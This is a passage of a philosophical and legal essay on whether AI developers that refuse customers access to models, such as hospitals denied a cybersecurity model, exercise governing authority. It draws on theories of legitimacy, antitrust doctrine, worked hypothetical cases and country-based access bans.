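Lazar's exception for decisions that are properly one person's to make covers deeply personal choices about relationships and some gifts. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) adds that the person herself may decide such matters however she likes, so the questions of who may decide them, and how, have trivial answers.

These examples do not settle whether refusing access to a company's product is like withholding a present. The two might be less alike if the person refused cannot replace the product, if the refusal is part of a set of standing rules about how people must behave, or if it determines which other people are exposed to harm.

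### Dependence

People depend on a supplier when it can withhold something they need and can't replace at reasonable cost. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a version of this test for businesses that build products on AI models. A business counts as relying on a model if switching would take substantial re-engineering and re-testing, or would measurably worsen its costs, quality or compliance. It doesn't have to show that it would collapse without the model.

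Dependence alone doesn't make a refusal an exercise of authority. Suppose a man will die without a new kidney, and his cousin is the only match. He depends on her, but she exercises no authority over him by refusing, because what happens to her body is hers to decide. A company's model is far less personal than a kidney, so the example doesn't show that Anthropic may refuse a hospital.

### Standing rules

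Lazar defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that make up an institution or community. Developers do something like this to their users when they write rules of use, train models to refuse requests that break them, and close accounts. Companies call part of this work aligning a model with human values, but Lazar thinks its real target is the user, whose options it removes. Abiri also calls this work governance rather than product design. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that terms of service can even determine what research a customer may do.

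These rules apply to people the developer has admitted. A hospital without an account doesn't have to follow them, so by this test merely refusing access isn't governing. But the threat of exclusion makes users follow the rules, and conditions of entry can change how outsiders behave. For example, Anthropic requires a hospital that wants Defense Access after 15 December to install phishing-resistant logins.

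Anthropic's October programme treats applicants much better than its private selection in April did, but it is also closer to governing, because organisations now have a reason to arrange their security to suit Anthropic. If a developer exercised authority only when it made rules for others to follow, it could avoid the duties of a government by keeping its criteria secret.

Many businesses that nobody regards as governments also make rules, as restaurants do with dress codes. Part of the difference is scale. Lazar argues that modest effects on each person can add up to a great deal of power when that power is concentrated enough. If one company set the dress code for most restaurants in a country, diners would reasonably want a say in it.

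### People outside the deal

Anthropic's choice of partners helped determine whose software got fixed first, and so which patients stayed exposed longer. The patients weren't customers and had no part in the decision.

Private choices often shift risks onto third parties. A locksmith who fits strong locks on one street may send burglars to the next, but she doesn't govern the people there, who can call another locksmith. If she were the only locksmith in the county, and chose streets by how much their residents could lose, her job would look more like a police chief's. This effect therefore matters most when the people affected have nobody else to turn to.

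The effect of refusing access on third parties can also count in the developer's favour. Anthropic withheld Mythos partly to protect people from attacks, and Fable's biology filter protects people who will never use Fable. A developer that decides how much danger strangers face owes them a justification, but protecting them may be a good justification.

| Case | Could the excluded replace it? | Standing rules? | Effect on third parties |
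| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A security organisation that got no donation in April 2026** | Yes, from other donors | None announced | Slight |
| **A hospital without Mythos Preview in April 2026** | Hardly, at first | None it could follow to get in | Its patients were less safe |
| **Windsurf in June 2025** | Mostly, but it had less than a week | None; a decision about one customer | Inconvenience for its users |
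| **A biologist whose question Fable blocks** | Often, with another developer's model | Yes, for all users | The filter may prevent a biological attack |
| **A hospital that fails Anthropic's vetting in December 2026** | More easily than in April | Yes, for all applicants | Its patients may be less safe |

The hospital in April has the strongest claim that Anthropic was doing more than declining to give a gift, even though Anthropic had set no rules for the hospital. The biologist is more clearly under Anthropic's rules but can leave more easily.

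A developer whose decision falls outside the gift exception doesn't necessarily need democratic authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt think the right way to make power legitimate depends on the kind of power and the drawbacks of each method, so consent may be enough in one case and democratic authorisation necessary in another. Lazar similarly distinguishes companies that hold power only because the public permits it, as most sellers do, from companies that do a job on the public's behalf that a public body might otherwise do. He holds the second group to nearly the same standards as officials. Anthropic looked like an ordinary seller when it cut off Windsurf, and more like a company doing a public job when it chose the Glasswing partners.

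### Customers who can leave

A developer can reply that its rules are only the terms of a contract, and that anyone who dislikes them can go elsewhere. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson considers a similar defence of employers in *Private Government* (2017). In her view, government exists wherever some people can give others orders backed by sanctions, and it is private when those who take the orders have no standing to demand reasons or a say. She thinks many American workplaces fit this description. She compares the defence that workers can quit to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate.

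Most users of Claude are in a much better position than these workers. An employer directs much of a worker's day, and quitting may cost her most of her income. Anthropic restricts what people do with one tool, and many users could switch by opening an account with another company. A business that has built its product around Claude is in a position closer to the worker's.

Anderson's account also seems to miss some of what developers do. Lazar objects that she concentrates, like theorists of the state, on orders backed by threats. Fable's biology filter passes a biologist's question to a weaker model, so the biologist has no order to disobey. Lazar imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, where the software won't carry out any attempt to break the designers' rules, such as stealing or hitting someone. A duty to obey would be pointless there, but residents could still ask what gave the designers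 the right to choose the rules.

If authority means the power to impose duties, the designers of Pre-Emptopolis don't exercise any, and neither does a developer that refuses a customer. Lazar concludes that philosophers should ask about the right to govern, which is broader than authority in this sense. This seems right, because a developer that refuses a hospital access may still owe it a justification, even though it gave the hospital no orders.

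Lazar also gives two direct answers to the claim that customers can leave. The first is that consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative, so a badly run platform that relies on its users' consent is taking advantage of its better-run rivals' efforts. This isn't very convincing, because customers of a bad restaurant can also leave only because better ones exist, and few people think the bad restaurant is taking advantage of the others. The second is that customers can't consent on behalf of other people who are harmed. This is more persuasive, because a hospital can change suppliers but its patients can't.

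Being able to leave also matters less if every supplier applies the same rule. A hospital that Anthropic turns away for weak security might fail OpenAI's checks too. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, several companies' closed models refused to help it, and it had to use open ones. Besanson and Celani describe a worry among regulators that companies will offer generous access early on and tighten it once customers have built their products around a model. A customer who could easily have gone elsewhere at the start may then find it expensive to leave.

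### Starting from the people excluded

Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, thinks Lazar should start with the rights of the people subject to power, because power is always power over someone. Lazar starts by asking who has the right to rule, which is a natural question about the state. Jørgensen would instead ask which options people must have to avoid oppression, and then require a justification for any limit on those options, whoever imposes it.

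Jørgensen's approach is well suited to exclusion because she considers options that institutions fail to make possible. American women couldn't get credit in their own names until 1974, and she stresses that this kind of exclusion needs no prohibition, because people can't use an option that nobody has opened to them. People can be married or have credit only if others recognise it. She contrasts these with generic options, such as speaking or selling things, which people can exercise in many ways and which are hard to block completely.

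An account with access to Mythos is like credit, since nobody can have one unless Anthropic grants it. Keeping one's own computers safe is a generic option. A hospital can do this by installing updates, hiring testers or using another model, so refusing it an account leaves that option mostly intact. But if attackers had tools so good that only a similar tool could keep them out, the hospital could not protect itself without an account somewhere. This helps explain why dependence matters. The hospital has no particular right to Anthropic's product, but it may well have a right to defend itself, which the refusal would then prevent it from doing.

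Jørgensen's approach also covers a hospital that nobody refused, perhaps because it had no staff to fill in the form. She notes that people can lose options through the uncoordinated actions of many others, without anyone ruling them. But the complaint is then about what the hospital is owed, and someone still has to show that it has the right in question. Nozick would say that it has only a right that others not interfere.

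Jørgensen wants people to have not only access but also influence over the rules that govern them. She borrows this from the philosopher Quill Kukla's idea of a right to the city, which includes changing the city's spaces as well as using them. Switching to a rival would protect the hospital but wouldn't give it any say in Anthropic's criteria.

### Inns, carriers and telephone lines

Courts have long had to decide when a business may turn people away. English common law required innkeepers to take in travellers, and common carriers to carry goods for anyone who would pay. In 1701 the judge John Holt gave the example of a rider whose horse loses a shoe on the road. He said the rider could sue a blacksmith who refused to replace it, because the smith had offered his trade to the public. But an innkeeper could turn people away when the inn was full, and a carrier could refuse dangerous goods.

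A traveller at nightfall had few alternatives to the nearest inn, a position that resembles dependence. But the common-law duty to serve travellers applied only to traders who offered to serve everyone. Anthropic offers Fable to the public but never offered Mythos Preview that way. By analogy, a developer could avoid the duty by never offering a model to the public, even if a hospital needed the model as badly as a traveller needed a bed. A developer that did offer its model to the public could still withhold hacking capabilities by relying on the exception for dangerous goods.

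American antitrust law has a more demanding test, known as the essential-facilities doctrine. In *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), MCI wanted to sell long-distance telephone services but could reach its customers only through local lines that AT&T controlled. AT&T refused some of the connections, provided them under an injunction, and promptly took them down when a higher court lifted it. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the jury's finding that the refusal was unlawful. It said that a claimant must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has denied it to a competitor, and that providing it is feasible.

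### Testing a frontier model

The court regarded local telephone service as a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the research organisation RAND found in 2024 that the market for foundation models, the models behind products such as ChatGPT, has some of the same characteristics. But by late 2026 there were several strong suppliers. In the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking ability, so Anthropic could have had a monopoly on that level of skill for a few weeks at most.

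Some firms could duplicate a frontier model and others couldn't. MCI couldn't practically have laid millions of miles of cable to homes and businesses. Similarly, Alder, the imaginary firm that tests hospitals' software, couldn't train a model like Mythos, but OpenAI could.

The hospital's claim fails because the doctrine requires the monopolist to have refused a competitor, and the hospital doesn't compete with Anthropic. Windsurf did compete with Anthropic, and Alder does now that Anthropic sells Claude Security. The doctrine exists to protect competition, so it fits the dispute over a coding tool better than the hospital's dispute over patients.

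Opening an account takes little work, but that may not be enough to show feasibility, because the court accepted that an owner may refuse for a legitimate business or technical reason, such as limited space. A shortage of computing power would presumably count, and so might the danger of misuse. AT&T argued that its refusal was in the public interest, but the jury was free to disbelieve it, partly because internal documents suggested "buying time" through "delaying tactics". A court hearing Alder's claim would want to see what Anthropic's managers had written about Alder as a competitor as well as about the risk of attacks.

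Alder would therefore get further than the hospital, but would probably still lose because Anthropic has no monopoly. Some lawyers think the test itself is a bad one. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* calls it circular, because a facility counts as essential if it meets the four conditions, but people can apply those conditions only if they already believe the facility is essential. The legal scholar Phillip Areeda objected that the doctrine starts by assuming all business assets are open to sharing.

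### The Supreme Court's caution

The US Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) made such claims harder to win. A customer of AT&T complained that Verizon, which ran New York's local telephone network, filled orders from rival companies late or not at all. The court rejected the claim and affirmed that a private business may generally choose whom it deals with, though this right has limits. It reasoned that forced sharing may discourage companies from building valuable things, requires judges to set prices and terms, and may help competitors collude. The court said it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognise or repudiate it.

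The court left one exception in place, from a case about ski resorts in Aspen. A company that owned three of the four mountains there had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and wouldn't even sell its rival tickets at the full retail price. The court thought this suggested that the company was willing to lose money to hurt a competitor. Windsurf was in a somewhat similar position, as an existing customer that said it was willing to pay, but Anthropic didn't have a comparable share of its market.

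Part of the court's reasoning could help people whom developers exclude. The court thought antitrust law would add little because regulators had already fined Verizon over the same failures and could make it share its network, whereas no regulator can make Anthropic give a hospital access. But the court also said that judges shouldn't impose a duty to deal that they can't adequately supervise, and supervising how a developer vets its customers would be demanding.

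### Europe relaxes its test

In the European Court of Justice's *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a dominant rival to deliver its paper through the rival's home-delivery scheme. It had to show, among other things, that the scheme was indispensable to its business, with no actual or potential substitute. It failed to show this because it could sell through shops or the post, and nothing prevented publishers from setting up another scheme. The court didn't think it was enough that the publisher's own paper was too small to support one. On this approach, Alder's inability to train a model would matter little if another large developer could train one.

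In 2025 the court declined to apply this strict condition to some digital platforms. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025), the energy company Enel X launched an app in Italy for finding and reserving electric car charging stations. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen, and the Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) notes that Enel's app continued to succeed without Android Auto, so access was hardly indispensable.

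The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) nevertheless held that a dominant company's refusal of access can be abusive even if access would only make the other company's app more attractive. The stricter condition, that access be indispensable, doesn't apply when the dominant company developed its platform for others to use as well as itself. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision* reports that an Italian appeal court later upheld the Italian competition authority's decision against Google.

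Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models so that other companies can build on them, which looks more like Android Auto than like a newspaper's delivery scheme. If either became dominant in Europe, a business it refused might not have to prove that the model was indispensable. But the Android Auto judgment allows a refusal where access would compromise the platform's security or integrity. A developer could try to extend this exception to the security of everyone else's computers, although the court was talking about the platform's own security.

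### What evidence would settle a case

All these tests except Jørgensen's depend largely on how easily people can replace what they have lost. This is partly a factual question, and answering it requires knowing how many comparable suppliers there are, how much it costs to switch, and how soon an equivalent will be available.

Suppose Anthropic refuses a hospital access to Mythos, exposing it to $20,000 a month in extra expected losses from attacks. A rival sells an equally good model, but connecting and testing it would cost $150,000. If an equivalent that the hospital can use cheaply will arrive in four months, waiting costs $80,000 and is the better choice. If it will take a year, waiting costs $240,000, so the hospital should switch to the rival, and the refusal costs it $150,000. Without a rival, it would lose the full $240,000. These costs measure how much the hospital depends on Anthropic,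 but someone still has to judge whether they are reasonable for a hospital to bear.

A count of suppliers should include only those that would accept this particular customer and whose models can do the customer's task. The leading open model scores only a little below Fable 5.2 on a general index, but this doesn't show that it finds flaws in hospital software equally well. A better test would be to run several models on the same hospital's code.

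How hard it is to switch suppliers depends partly on how much notice the customer gets. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week, while OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks. A supplier can also push customers out without refusing them, by serving them more slowly than its own products. Besanson and Celani suggest comparing response times and failures for a developer's own products with those for outside customers on similar terms. An auditor would flag gaps that stayed above a threshold, such as 15% over a week, unless the developer had documented an objective reason.

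How long an equivalent model will take to arrive is the hardest factor to know when the decision has to be made. Anthropic overestimated how long its rivals would need. For a hospital, the date matters less than who else gets the model, because if it has to wait for an open model, its attackers can download that model on the same day.

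## Whether authority survives an unjust distribution

Suppose that in April the hospital did depend on Anthropic, and that Anthropic exercised a kind of authority when it chose which organisations would get Mythos Preview. If the choice was unfair, one could say either that Anthropic had lost the right to choose or that it still had the right but had used it badly.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that people should try to reform a legitimate institution that has faults, but may reject an illegitimate one outright. People also have content-independent reasons to support a legitimate institution, or at least not to interfere with it, meaning reasons that don't depend on the merits of a particular rule. For example, a club member who agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow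 the one about guests, even if she thinks it silly.

If Anthropic kept its right to choose who got access, an excluded hospital should have pressed for a better list without interfering with the scheme in the meantime. If Anthropic had lost that right, the hospital did not have this reason not to interfere, though stealing a copy of the model would still have been wrong.

### Rawls on tolerable injustice

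Rawls thinks that a properly authorised body keeps its right to decide as long as its decisions are not too unjust. Estlund (1996), in *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice in John Rawls's Political Liberalism*, explains that for Rawls a legitimate government must guarantee basic liberties such as free speech and the vote, but need not satisfy the difference principle. A government that does much less for the poor than it could is therefore unjust but may still be legitimate.

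Rawls treats unjust distributions differently from violations of equal liberties partly because people can usually see when a government has violated those liberties. To tell whether an economic system does as much as possible for the worst off, they would need more information than they are likely to have. They also find it harder to agree on the right principle of distribution.

Both points apply to AI models. When a town has 1,000 hours of AI work to share, the fairest division depends on what the heavy users do with their hours, and people may reasonably disagree about that. So on Rawls's view, a public body with the right to allocate Mythos would rarely lose that right just because its list was unfair.

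Sleat (2015), in *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought*, doubts that Rawls and other liberals can separate justice from legitimacy. On his reading, they call a state legitimate if everyone subject to it could agree to its basic structure, and just if everyone could agree to the principles that regulate that structure. These tests are so similar that a state that fails one will fail the other. If Sleat is right, the hospital's complaints about justice and legitimacy are the same complaint.

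On Estlund's reading, Rawls can reply that the test of legitimacy covers only constitutional essentials, and that people with rival theories of fair distribution can accept the same essentials. A legislature can therefore adopt an inferior theory and keep its right to legislate.

### Buchanan on basic rights

In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, Buchanan (2002) gives justice a larger role than Rawls does, because he treats it as the source of the right to rule. He considers rulers legitimate if they do a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of everyone they rule, respect those rights in doing so, and did not come to power by wrongly removing a legitimate ruler.

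Buchanan's argument starts from a duty he thinks everyone has to help ensure that all people have institutions that protect their basic rights, provided the burden isn't excessive. Suppose you could prevent a murder by signalling to a nearby police officer. If you didn't, you could hardly claim to respect the victim as an equal merely because you weren't the murderer. Buchanan takes the duty to be one of justice, and thinks that making people fulfil it violates none of their rights. Protecting people's rights takes institutions that make and enforce laws. Rulers who use force for this purpose therefore wrong nobody just by using it, as long as they meet the three conditions. If they stop protecting basic rights, they lose what justified their power.

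Buchanan adds that where a society can authorise its rulers democratically, only a democratic government can be legitimate. An occupying army might be legitimate in a country whose state has collapsed, but not in one with working elections.

This theory doesn't apply directly to a developer. Buchanan uses "political power" to mean an attempt to monopolise the making and enforcing of law in a territory, and Anthropic isn't trying to do that. But he also says that prison managers, who make rules and enforce them on inmates, use power that the state has delegated to them or allowed them to have. Developers are in a somewhat similar position, since they choose their customers with the state's permission. If their choices left people's basic rights unprotected, the failure would count first against the state for allowing it, and would give the state a reason to withdraw its permission.

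### Simmons and Pettit on separate questions

Simmons (1999) argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* that even a good institution has no right to rule people who haven't consented to it. His example is Nozick's minimal state, which protects everyone and redistributes nothing. If outsiders imposed such a state on people by force, it would keep all its good qualities but have no more right to punish wrongdoers than any group of its subjects has.

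The right to rule is held over each person separately, so a state can be legitimate with respect to some of its subjects and not others. Anthropic therefore had authority over the Glasswing partners, who had signed its terms, even if its list was unfair. It had no authority over the hospital, and a fair list would not have given it any. The organisations with the strongest complaint about the list were thus the ones over which Anthropic had no authority in the first place.

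But Simmons doesn't make authority completely independent of justice. In a footnote on Locke, he says that people can't bind themselves by consenting to immoral arrangements. Suppose a partner promised Anthropic never to tell outsiders what it found, then discovered a flaw that would let an attacker shut down a hospital's ventilators. If keeping quiet would be gravely immoral, the promise wouldn't bind the partner.

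Pettit also separates the two questions, but he bases legitimacy on control, while Simmons bases it on consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit defends democracy as uniquely able to protect citizens from domination, and he bases legitimacy on their having equal control. A state whose citizens share control can therefore adopt an unfair policy and remain legitimate, while a kind ruler whom nobody controls is never legitimate, however fair his policies. No hospital had any control over Anthropic's list, so on this view a fairer list would have been better, but Anthropic would still have had no right to draw it up.

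Fair lotteries pose a difficulty for both philosophers. If a developer held one for a few places, most people would think that the losers shouldn't take the winners' places, although the losers had neither agreed to the lottery nor controlled it. Simmons could answer that the losers owe this to the winners and not to the developer. That answer is convincing for a lottery, but it wouldn't apply to a rule whose only purpose was to please the developer.

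### Does a company get the same leeway?

Companies would find Rawls's answer the most attractive, because it would let them make unfair choices and keep their right to choose. But Rawls developed it for constitutional democracies, where, as Langvatn explains, citizens are subject to the laws and are also their joint authors. A citizen who loses a vote has had the chance to speak, to challenge the majority's reasons and to try again, so she can accept the law as partly hers. Rawls bases her duty to accept it on her role as a citizen. A hospital has no such role at Anthropic, because it can't vote on the criteria for access or replace the people who set them.

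Part of Rawls's argument does apply to companies. Reasonable people will disagree about who should get a model like Mythos first, and if everyone ignored the lists they thought unfair, no list would work. But this shows only that people need some list. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people may agree an institution is necessary without agreeing that any particular one deserves their support.

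The argument for giving a developer leeway is weakest where its refusals do the most harm, because a hospital that depends on one developer can neither vote on its rules nor leave. Citizens usually can't leave their state, but they can vote, and ordinary customers can leave a company whose rules they can't vote on.

A defender of the developers can reply that competition, contracts and the law do for customers much of what voting does for citizens. If a company treats its customers unfairly, rivals can attract them. A contract settles the terms in advance, and OpenAI's contract with Cursor prevented it from simply cutting off access overnight. Customers are also citizens, and their representatives made, and can change, the laws that let companies choose their customers. Rawls himself thinks that a sufficiently just constitution can make an ordinary statute legitimate even when some people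 consider it unjust. Perhaps a sufficiently just legal system can do something similar for the decisions it leaves to companies.

This reply works fairly well against Windsurf, which had other suppliers, a contract and the protection of competition law, but badly against the hospital in April. For the first few weeks no rival offered anything comparable to Mythos, and the hospital had no contract. Even a hospital that signed Anthropic's terms would have consented only weakly if it had no other protection. Buchanan and Keohane similarly say that weak democracies hardly join the World Trade Organization (WTO) voluntarily, because staying out would harm them so much.

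The law gave the hospital little more help. Even in a democracy, officials make many decisions that voters know nothing about. Buchanan and Keohane think it is clearly inadequate to reply that the public has consented, in some very general way, to whatever officials do. That reply is even weaker for Anthropic, because no official asked it to choose who should get such a model, and legislators had never considered the question. If Congress debated the question and decided to leave it to developers, their choices would have much more democratic support than they have under a law that doesn't mention the subject.

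So a developer has some of a government's leeway, and how much depends on how well these substitutes work for the people it refuses.

### A standard for institutions that aren't democracies

Buchanan and Keohane faced a similar problem with bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which make rules for billions of people who can't vote on them. They thought state consent was not enough, because many states are tyrannies, and they saw no prospect of a world democracy. They proposed a standard that requires more than state consent but less than world democracy. Keohane later adapted it to places that have neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public.

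A company is a harder case than the WTO. Governments set up the WTO to serve common purposes, whereas Anthropic answers to investors and profits from its choices. But this is a reason to apply the standard more strictly, since in both cases people with no vote have to decide whether to respect someone else's decisions.

The standard's three main criteria are minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity. Buchanan and Keohane call them "counting principles", a phrase from Rawls. An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of them it meets and the better it meets them. It may fail one and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it is able and willing to improve. Project Glasswing, from its launch in April until Anthropic opened applications in October, is a good test of the standard.

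An institution is minimally acceptable if it doesn't persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. Anthropic would have failed this standard if it had kept supplying a partner that it knew was using Mythos to attack hospitals. It didn't fail just because most hospitals didn't have access to the model. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. They say that even if only one institution can help, someone still has to show that it has a duty to do so.

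Buchanan's example of the police officer suggests that a developer must at least report the dangerous flaws it finds. If Anthropic knows of a dangerous flaw in a hospital's software, telling whoever can fix it is little more of a burden than signalling to the officer, but giving the hospital a model that might leak could seriously harm other people. A developer that reports such flaws should therefore meet the minimum, even if it keeps the model to itself. Anthropic probably met it, since it reported flaws to open-source maintainers faster than some of them could handle.

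Comparative benefit requires an institution to provide something valuable that people couldn't otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly more good and could be adopted without too much disruption or violating basic rights. Glasswing did more good than keeping Mythos secret would have, because the partners fixed thousands of flaws. It was probably also better than general release, which would have given attackers the model while most defenders were still unprepared. A public body might have chosen the partners more fairly, but none was ready to.

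Anthropic therefore has a good claim to have passed in April, but the comparison gets harder to pass as the alternatives improve. Buchanan and Keohane don't expect an institution to be the best possible, but they think that if it remains much less effective than it could easily be, its managers are either incompetent or not serious about its purpose. If Anthropic could have safely served thousands of organisations by the summer but still served only the original 50, it would have failed.

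An institution lacks integrity if it shows a pattern of glaring differences between what it does and the goals or procedures it announces. One of Buchanan and Keohane's examples is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The IMF in the 1990s is a closer parallel to selective access, because it systematically relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

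Glasswing would pass if Anthropic chose organisations by how much other people relied on their software, and didn't favour its business partners over other equally important organisations. The omission of healthcare in April counts against Anthropic, but it acknowledged the gap and added more organisations within two months, as one would hope of an institution with integrity. Outsiders can't check whether it favoured its partners, because it didn't name most of the organisations it first admitted.

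Buchanan and Keohane argue that outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the three criteria, but can usually tell whether it is giving them the information they need to find out. If it persistently refuses, outsiders should presume that it is illegitimate, just as someone buying a used car should be suspicious if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

A developer has a better excuse for secrecy than the car seller, because thieves could use a full list of the organisations with Mythos to choose targets. The presumption in favour of openness is strong, but an institution can rebut it. Anthropic could, for example, let an outside auditor see the names and publish only totals for each sector.

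It would also have to let people challenge the criteria themselves. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Anthropic could likewise account for every choice to its investors without giving hospitals any way to argue that the criteria were wrong.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it. The American government gave something like this consent to Glasswing from June, when it showed it could force Anthropic to withdraw its models and then let the company restore them.

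### Fifty hospitals and 5,000

Suppose 5,050 hospitals run the same old software and face the same attackers. Each expects to lose $200,000 a year to attacks, or $50,000 if it has a certain developer's model. The developer gives the model to 50 of them. Together, those 50 save $7.5 million a year, while the other 5,000 miss out on savings of $750 million a year. The following versions of this case differ only in the developer's reason.

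In one version, the developer has enough chips to serve only 50 hospitals, so it draws lots. Any other 50 would have saved the same amount, and each hospital had the same chance of winning, 1 in 101. The result is very unequal but hard to call unfair. This assumes the shortage is real. If the developer were using enough chips for another 500 hospitals to generate advertisements, it would have to explain why advertisements came before hospitals.

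In another version, the developer has plenty of chips but worries about leaks, each of which would do $500 million of damage to other people. The 50 hospitals have excellent controls, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year. For each of the others, the chance is 1 in 500. Admitting one of the 50 causes $50,000 of expected damage and saves $150,000. Admitting one of the others saves the same amount but causes $1 million of expected damage. If the developer admitted all 5,000, it could expect about ten leaks a year, costing about $5 billion. It is right to refuse the others, though many may have weak controls only because they are poor, and someone may owe them help to improve those controls.

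In the last version, there are plenty of chips and all the hospitals have excellent controls. The developer's investors own shares in 100 of the hospitals, and the developer picks 50 of those. Refusing the other 5,000 avoids $250 million of expected damage from leaks but prevents $750 million of savings, so the refusals make people $500 million worse off overall.

The table shows how the judgements change. It applies Rawls's and Buchanan's tests as if the developer held public power.

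| | Shortage, with a lottery | Safety | Favouring investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Is the result fair?** | Probably | Probably, if the others get help to qualify | No |
| **Is the injustice tolerable for Rawls?** | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but not if the developer broke its own rules |
| **Does it protect basic rights, as Buchanan requires?** | As far as it can | Yes, on balance | Doubtful, since it could protect many more patients |
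| **Does it have authority over the 5,000, for Simmons and Pettit?** | No | No | No |
| **Comparative benefit** | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Integrity** | Pass | Pass, if its estimates are honest | Fail, if it hid the reason |

A developer that openly put investors first would meet the standard of integrity but fail that of comparative benefit. On Buchanan and Keohane's approach, its claim to legitimacy would be a little better than that of a developer that lied about its priorities. That seems reasonable, because the hospitals it would refuse would at least know not to waste time applying.

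Only Simmons and Pettit give the same answer in every version of the case. This need not be a weakness, because the developer's reason can matter without affecting its authority. Suppose one of the 50 hospitals offers to share its login with the director of a hospital that the developer refused. If the developer's reason is that chips are scarce, accepting would take computing time from a hospital that won the draw. If the reason is the danger of leaks, accepting would impose $1 million of expected damage on other people to save her own hospital $150,000. In the version with the investors, she would displace nobody and do more good than harm, and the only strong objection would be that the other hospital had promised not to share its login.

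The director can work this out without assuming that the developer has any authority over her. So Simmons and Pettit seem to be right that the duties of people a company excludes depend on the effects of getting round the refusal. Rawls's answer is more useful for a public body, which can have authority over the hospitals it turns away and may have to keep that authority even after it makes some bad decisions.

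The director probably doesn't know which version she is in, because in all of them she sees 50 hospitals with the model and 5,000 without it. If the developer claimed to have held a lottery, a list of the 50 hospitals would help. Investors own shares in 100 of the 5,050 hospitals, so a fair lottery would pick about one of those on average, and the chance of picking ten or more would be less than one in ten million. But if the developer claimed to have chosen on safety, outsiders would also need to know how the refused hospitals had scored, because hospitals with rich investors may well have better controls.

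## Whether a firm owes justification to people in other countries

Suppose 4,000 of the 5,050 hospitals in that example are outside the developer's home country. An American patient has a little democratic control over an American developer, because she votes for the legislators who let it choose its customers, but a Kenyan patient has none. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from the United States and China, so most of the world's people are in the Kenyan patient's position. If a developer has to justify its refusals to these people, good reasons may be enough, or it may also have to give them a say.

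### How companies exclude by country

Anthropic's terms forbid people to use its services outside a list of supported countries, which doesn't include China. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2025 that OpenAI's products were also unavailable there, though some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional ban to cover who owns a company as well as where it is located. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported country, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. So a shipping firm in Singapore can't use Claude if a Shanghai company owns 60% of it, even if all its staff and customers are Singaporean. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans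 China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of foreign ownership, and said it could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions.

Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. A subsidiary might use Claude to build something that ends up with the Chinese military. Anthropic added that such firms could train their own models on Claude's answers and compete with "trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States and allied countries".

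Companies also exclude foreigners without announcing a ban. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only in the United States for its first five months. All eleven outside organisations that joined Project Glasswing at its launch were American, and Leicht describes officials in allied capitals noticing this as they read the list. No rule kept foreign organisations out, so a foreign hospital had nothing to challenge.

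The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* says that companies tend to over-comply with export restrictions, refusing more customers than the law requires. They have an incentive to do so, because a company may face a penalty for serving a customer it should have refused, but usually loses only the sale if it refuses one it could have served.

### Where people use AI

Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI in each country. By its latest estimate, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used such a tool in the second quarter of 2026, up one percentage point from the first (Infobae, *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar*, September 2026). Some of the country figures below come from Al Bayan's report on the UAE's lead in AI use (2026).

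| Place | Share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| **United Arab Emirates** | 73.3% |
| **Singapore** | 64.3% |
| **France** | 49.6% |
| **South Korea** | 40.6% |
| **United States** | 33.0% |
| **Germany** | 32.3% |
| **Global North** | 28.8% |
| **Global South** | 16.2% |

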